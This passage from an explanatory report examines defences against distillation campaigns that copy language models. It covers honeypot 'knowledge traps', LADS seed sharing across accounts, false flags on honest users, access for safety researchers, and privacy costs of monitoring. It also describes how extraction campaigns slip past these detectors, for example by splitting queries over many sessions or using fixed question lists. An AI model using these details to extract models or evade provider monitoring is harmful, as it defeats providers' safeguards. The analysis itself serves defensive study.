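2. Each answer mentions three other obscure subjects from the set, so following them never leads back to useful material.
3. The system gives each query a suspicion score. Long prompts, words such as "define" and "explain", and continued use within a session all raise it.
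4. When the score passes 0.6, the system adds a sentence to the model's normal answer that mentions one of the obscure subjects.
5. If the attacker asks about that subject, the system gives the prepared answer, which leads to three more.

Dai and Dong tested the trap with 500 queries to GPT-4.1 on medicine, finance and law. They measured how often the copy agreed with the original on five benchmarks and compared the trap with other defences.

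| Defence | Average agreement | Harm to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | None |
| PRADA | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| Altered outputs | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet, an earlier trap | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | None measured |

The trap did best on both measures, and none of 8,242 innocent queries set it off. That test was weak, though, because all the queries were benchmark questions rather than real conversations. In a separate test of heavy legitimate users, the 95th percentile of the suspicion scores reached as high as 0.57, just below the threshold, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 5 per cent crossed it.

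A wrongly flagged person would still get the model's normal answer, followed by the extra sentence. But that sentence could mislead them, even though the planted facts are true. One template presents the obscure subject as similar to whatever the user asked about and as a complementary view of it. A patient who asked about blood pressure might take that as a recommendation of humoral pathology.

The trap would also have little effect on the campaigns providers have reported. When Dai and Dong divided the 500 queries among 20 sessions, agreement fell by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Each session had 25 queries, and the system typically didn't react until about the 22nd. In OpenAI's July case, users averaged four extraction requests each. The trap also had almost no effect on attackers who used a fixed list of questions instead of choosing them based on the model's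 answers. A company that forwards its own customers' prompts doesn't choose them that way either.

### Reusing randomness across accounts

Diao, Gai and colleagues designed *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, or LADS, to work against campaigns that use many accounts. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Ordinarily, each request gets its own seed. LADS chooses the seed in three steps.

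1. The provider sorts queries into groups with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many times the account has asked about something in that group.
3. It calculates the seed from the group and the count.

An account's first question about quadratic equations gets one seed and its second gets another, so its answers vary as usual. But every account's first question in that group gets the same seed. If 50 accounts send an identical first question, they all get the same answer, so the actor has one training example instead of 50.

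LADS should help most when a campaign has many more accounts than subjects. The gap between a copy's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. If K accounts send T queries each, n is normally K·T. In the simplest version of LADS, every account gets the same series of answers, so n is only T. This means 100 accounts provide no more independent examples than one would, and the gap is ten times as large as usual. In the full version, Diao and colleagues show that n behaves like N·T, where N is the number of subject groups the campaign's questions fall into.

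To test LADS on language models, Diao and colleagues asked each training question in ten different wordings. They gave wordings in the same group the same seed 70 per cent of the time, to allow for sorting errors.

| Test | Copy | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
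| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH (harder problems) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copies still made more than half of the gains they would otherwise have made. The test also favored the method, because much of the training data was the same problems reworded. A campaign of thousands of distinct problems would have fewer repeated answers to lose.

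Someone with one account gets answers as varied as before. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that academic teams testing a model from many accounts would see less variety, and suggest giving them separate access without shared seeds. Pupils could also be affected. If thirty of them pasted in the same essay question as their first query on the subject, LADS would give them all the same essay, and their teacher might reasonably suspect copying.

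RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter distillation, because the incentive to copy remains even if they make copying more expensive or the copies worse. It concludes that broader policy may be necessary. The LADS results fit this view, since a company that can't afford to develop a strong model itself might be happy with 60 per cent of the gain.

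### Who gets caught by mistake

Many honest customers match the warning signs in the agencies' advisory. Help Net Security's list includes use around the clock without idle periods, which is also typical of a coding agent left running overnight. The list also includes new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, but a customer might do this after subscribing to meet a deadline the same day. A sudden change in identifying metadata may only mean that a customer has gone abroad or bought a new laptop.

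The Cursor customer who averaged a request every 90 seconds and the OpenAI user who reported a ban for distillation would both have trouble proving their use was normal, because the provider holds most of the evidence and may not want to reveal how its detector works.

On a shared network, a flag can affect people who have done nothing unusual, such as students whose university's IP address looks suspicious because of one prober.

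Appeals correct some mistakes, but the share of suspensions a provider reverses is a poor measure of how many were wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 suspended users are innocent, half of them appeal, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those cases as mistakes. The provider reverses 40 suspensions, or 0.4 per cent, although 1 per cent were wrong. People with free accounts may be especially unlikely to appeal, since opening another account is easier.

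### Access for safety researchers

Safety researchers send the kinds of prompts that detectors are meant to find. The UK AI Security Institute could run its 660,000-query search because its accounts were exempt from bans. The researchers who reported the reasoning flaw in July used methods related to those of the campaign that OpenAI was about to disrupt. OpenAI confirmed their findings and strengthened its protections. The companies might have learned about the flaw only from people exploiting it if they had closed the researchers' accounts after the first attempts.

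One possible solution is a safe harbour, in which a provider promises not to suspend or sue researchers who follow agreed rules and report what they find. The provider could approve researchers in advance or restore their accounts after an appeal. Advance approval prevents interruptions but favours people at well-known institutions. Anyone can appeal, but a suspension can ruin an experiment that is already under way.

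Exemptions also attract impostors. Fraudsters have opened accounts with Anthropic through security research programmes, among other routes. A provider can reduce that risk by limiting an exemption to a named project, a set period and a maximum number of queries. It can also keep logging the traffic, so that a researcher permitted to look for jailbreaks can't use the same account to collect millions of training examples unnoticed.

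### What detection costs in privacy

A provider that looks for campaigns across accounts has to compare what different customers send, but many of those customers want it to keep as little of their data as possible. OpenAI normally keeps its logs for 30 days, which would be just long enough to cover the four weeks of past traffic that Khilar's monitor uses. It wouldn't be long enough for the old, frozen reference data that Khilar recommends for detecting slow campaigns, unless the provider kept summaries after deleting the text.

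Some methods need to store very little data. The sequential test for repeated flags keeps one number per account, and LADS keeps a count for each group of questions an account has asked about. These counts can still be sensitive, because a count of 40 in a group about cancer treatment reveals something about the account's owner even if the questions themselves aren't stored.

Aggregate analysis lets staff study traffic without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group while leaving out private details. Clio drops groups with too few people. Anthropic reported that Clio had revealed a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, even though no conversation broke the rules on its own.

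Grouped analysis is suited to finding campaigns that use thousands of accounts, but the minimum group size that protects individuals can also hide a small campaign. To act on a finding, the provider has to identify the accounts in the group, and their owners then lose the protection that grouping gave them. The newer schemes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can leave the text under the customer's control, face the same difficulty when an alert needs investigating.

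Comparing queries across users can also leak information about one user's queries to another. Blacklight refuses a query that closely matches an earlier one from any account. If a language model's provider did the same, someone could submit a draft announcement of a merger between two companies, and a refusal would suggest that somebody else had recently sent something similar. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) includes filters of this kind among the system components that can expose users' queries.

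The provider can prevent some of this by recording a match without refusing the query, then acting later if other evidence supports the match. The delay gives a real campaign more time to collect answers and makes it harder for a wrongly flagged customer to work out which query caused the flag.
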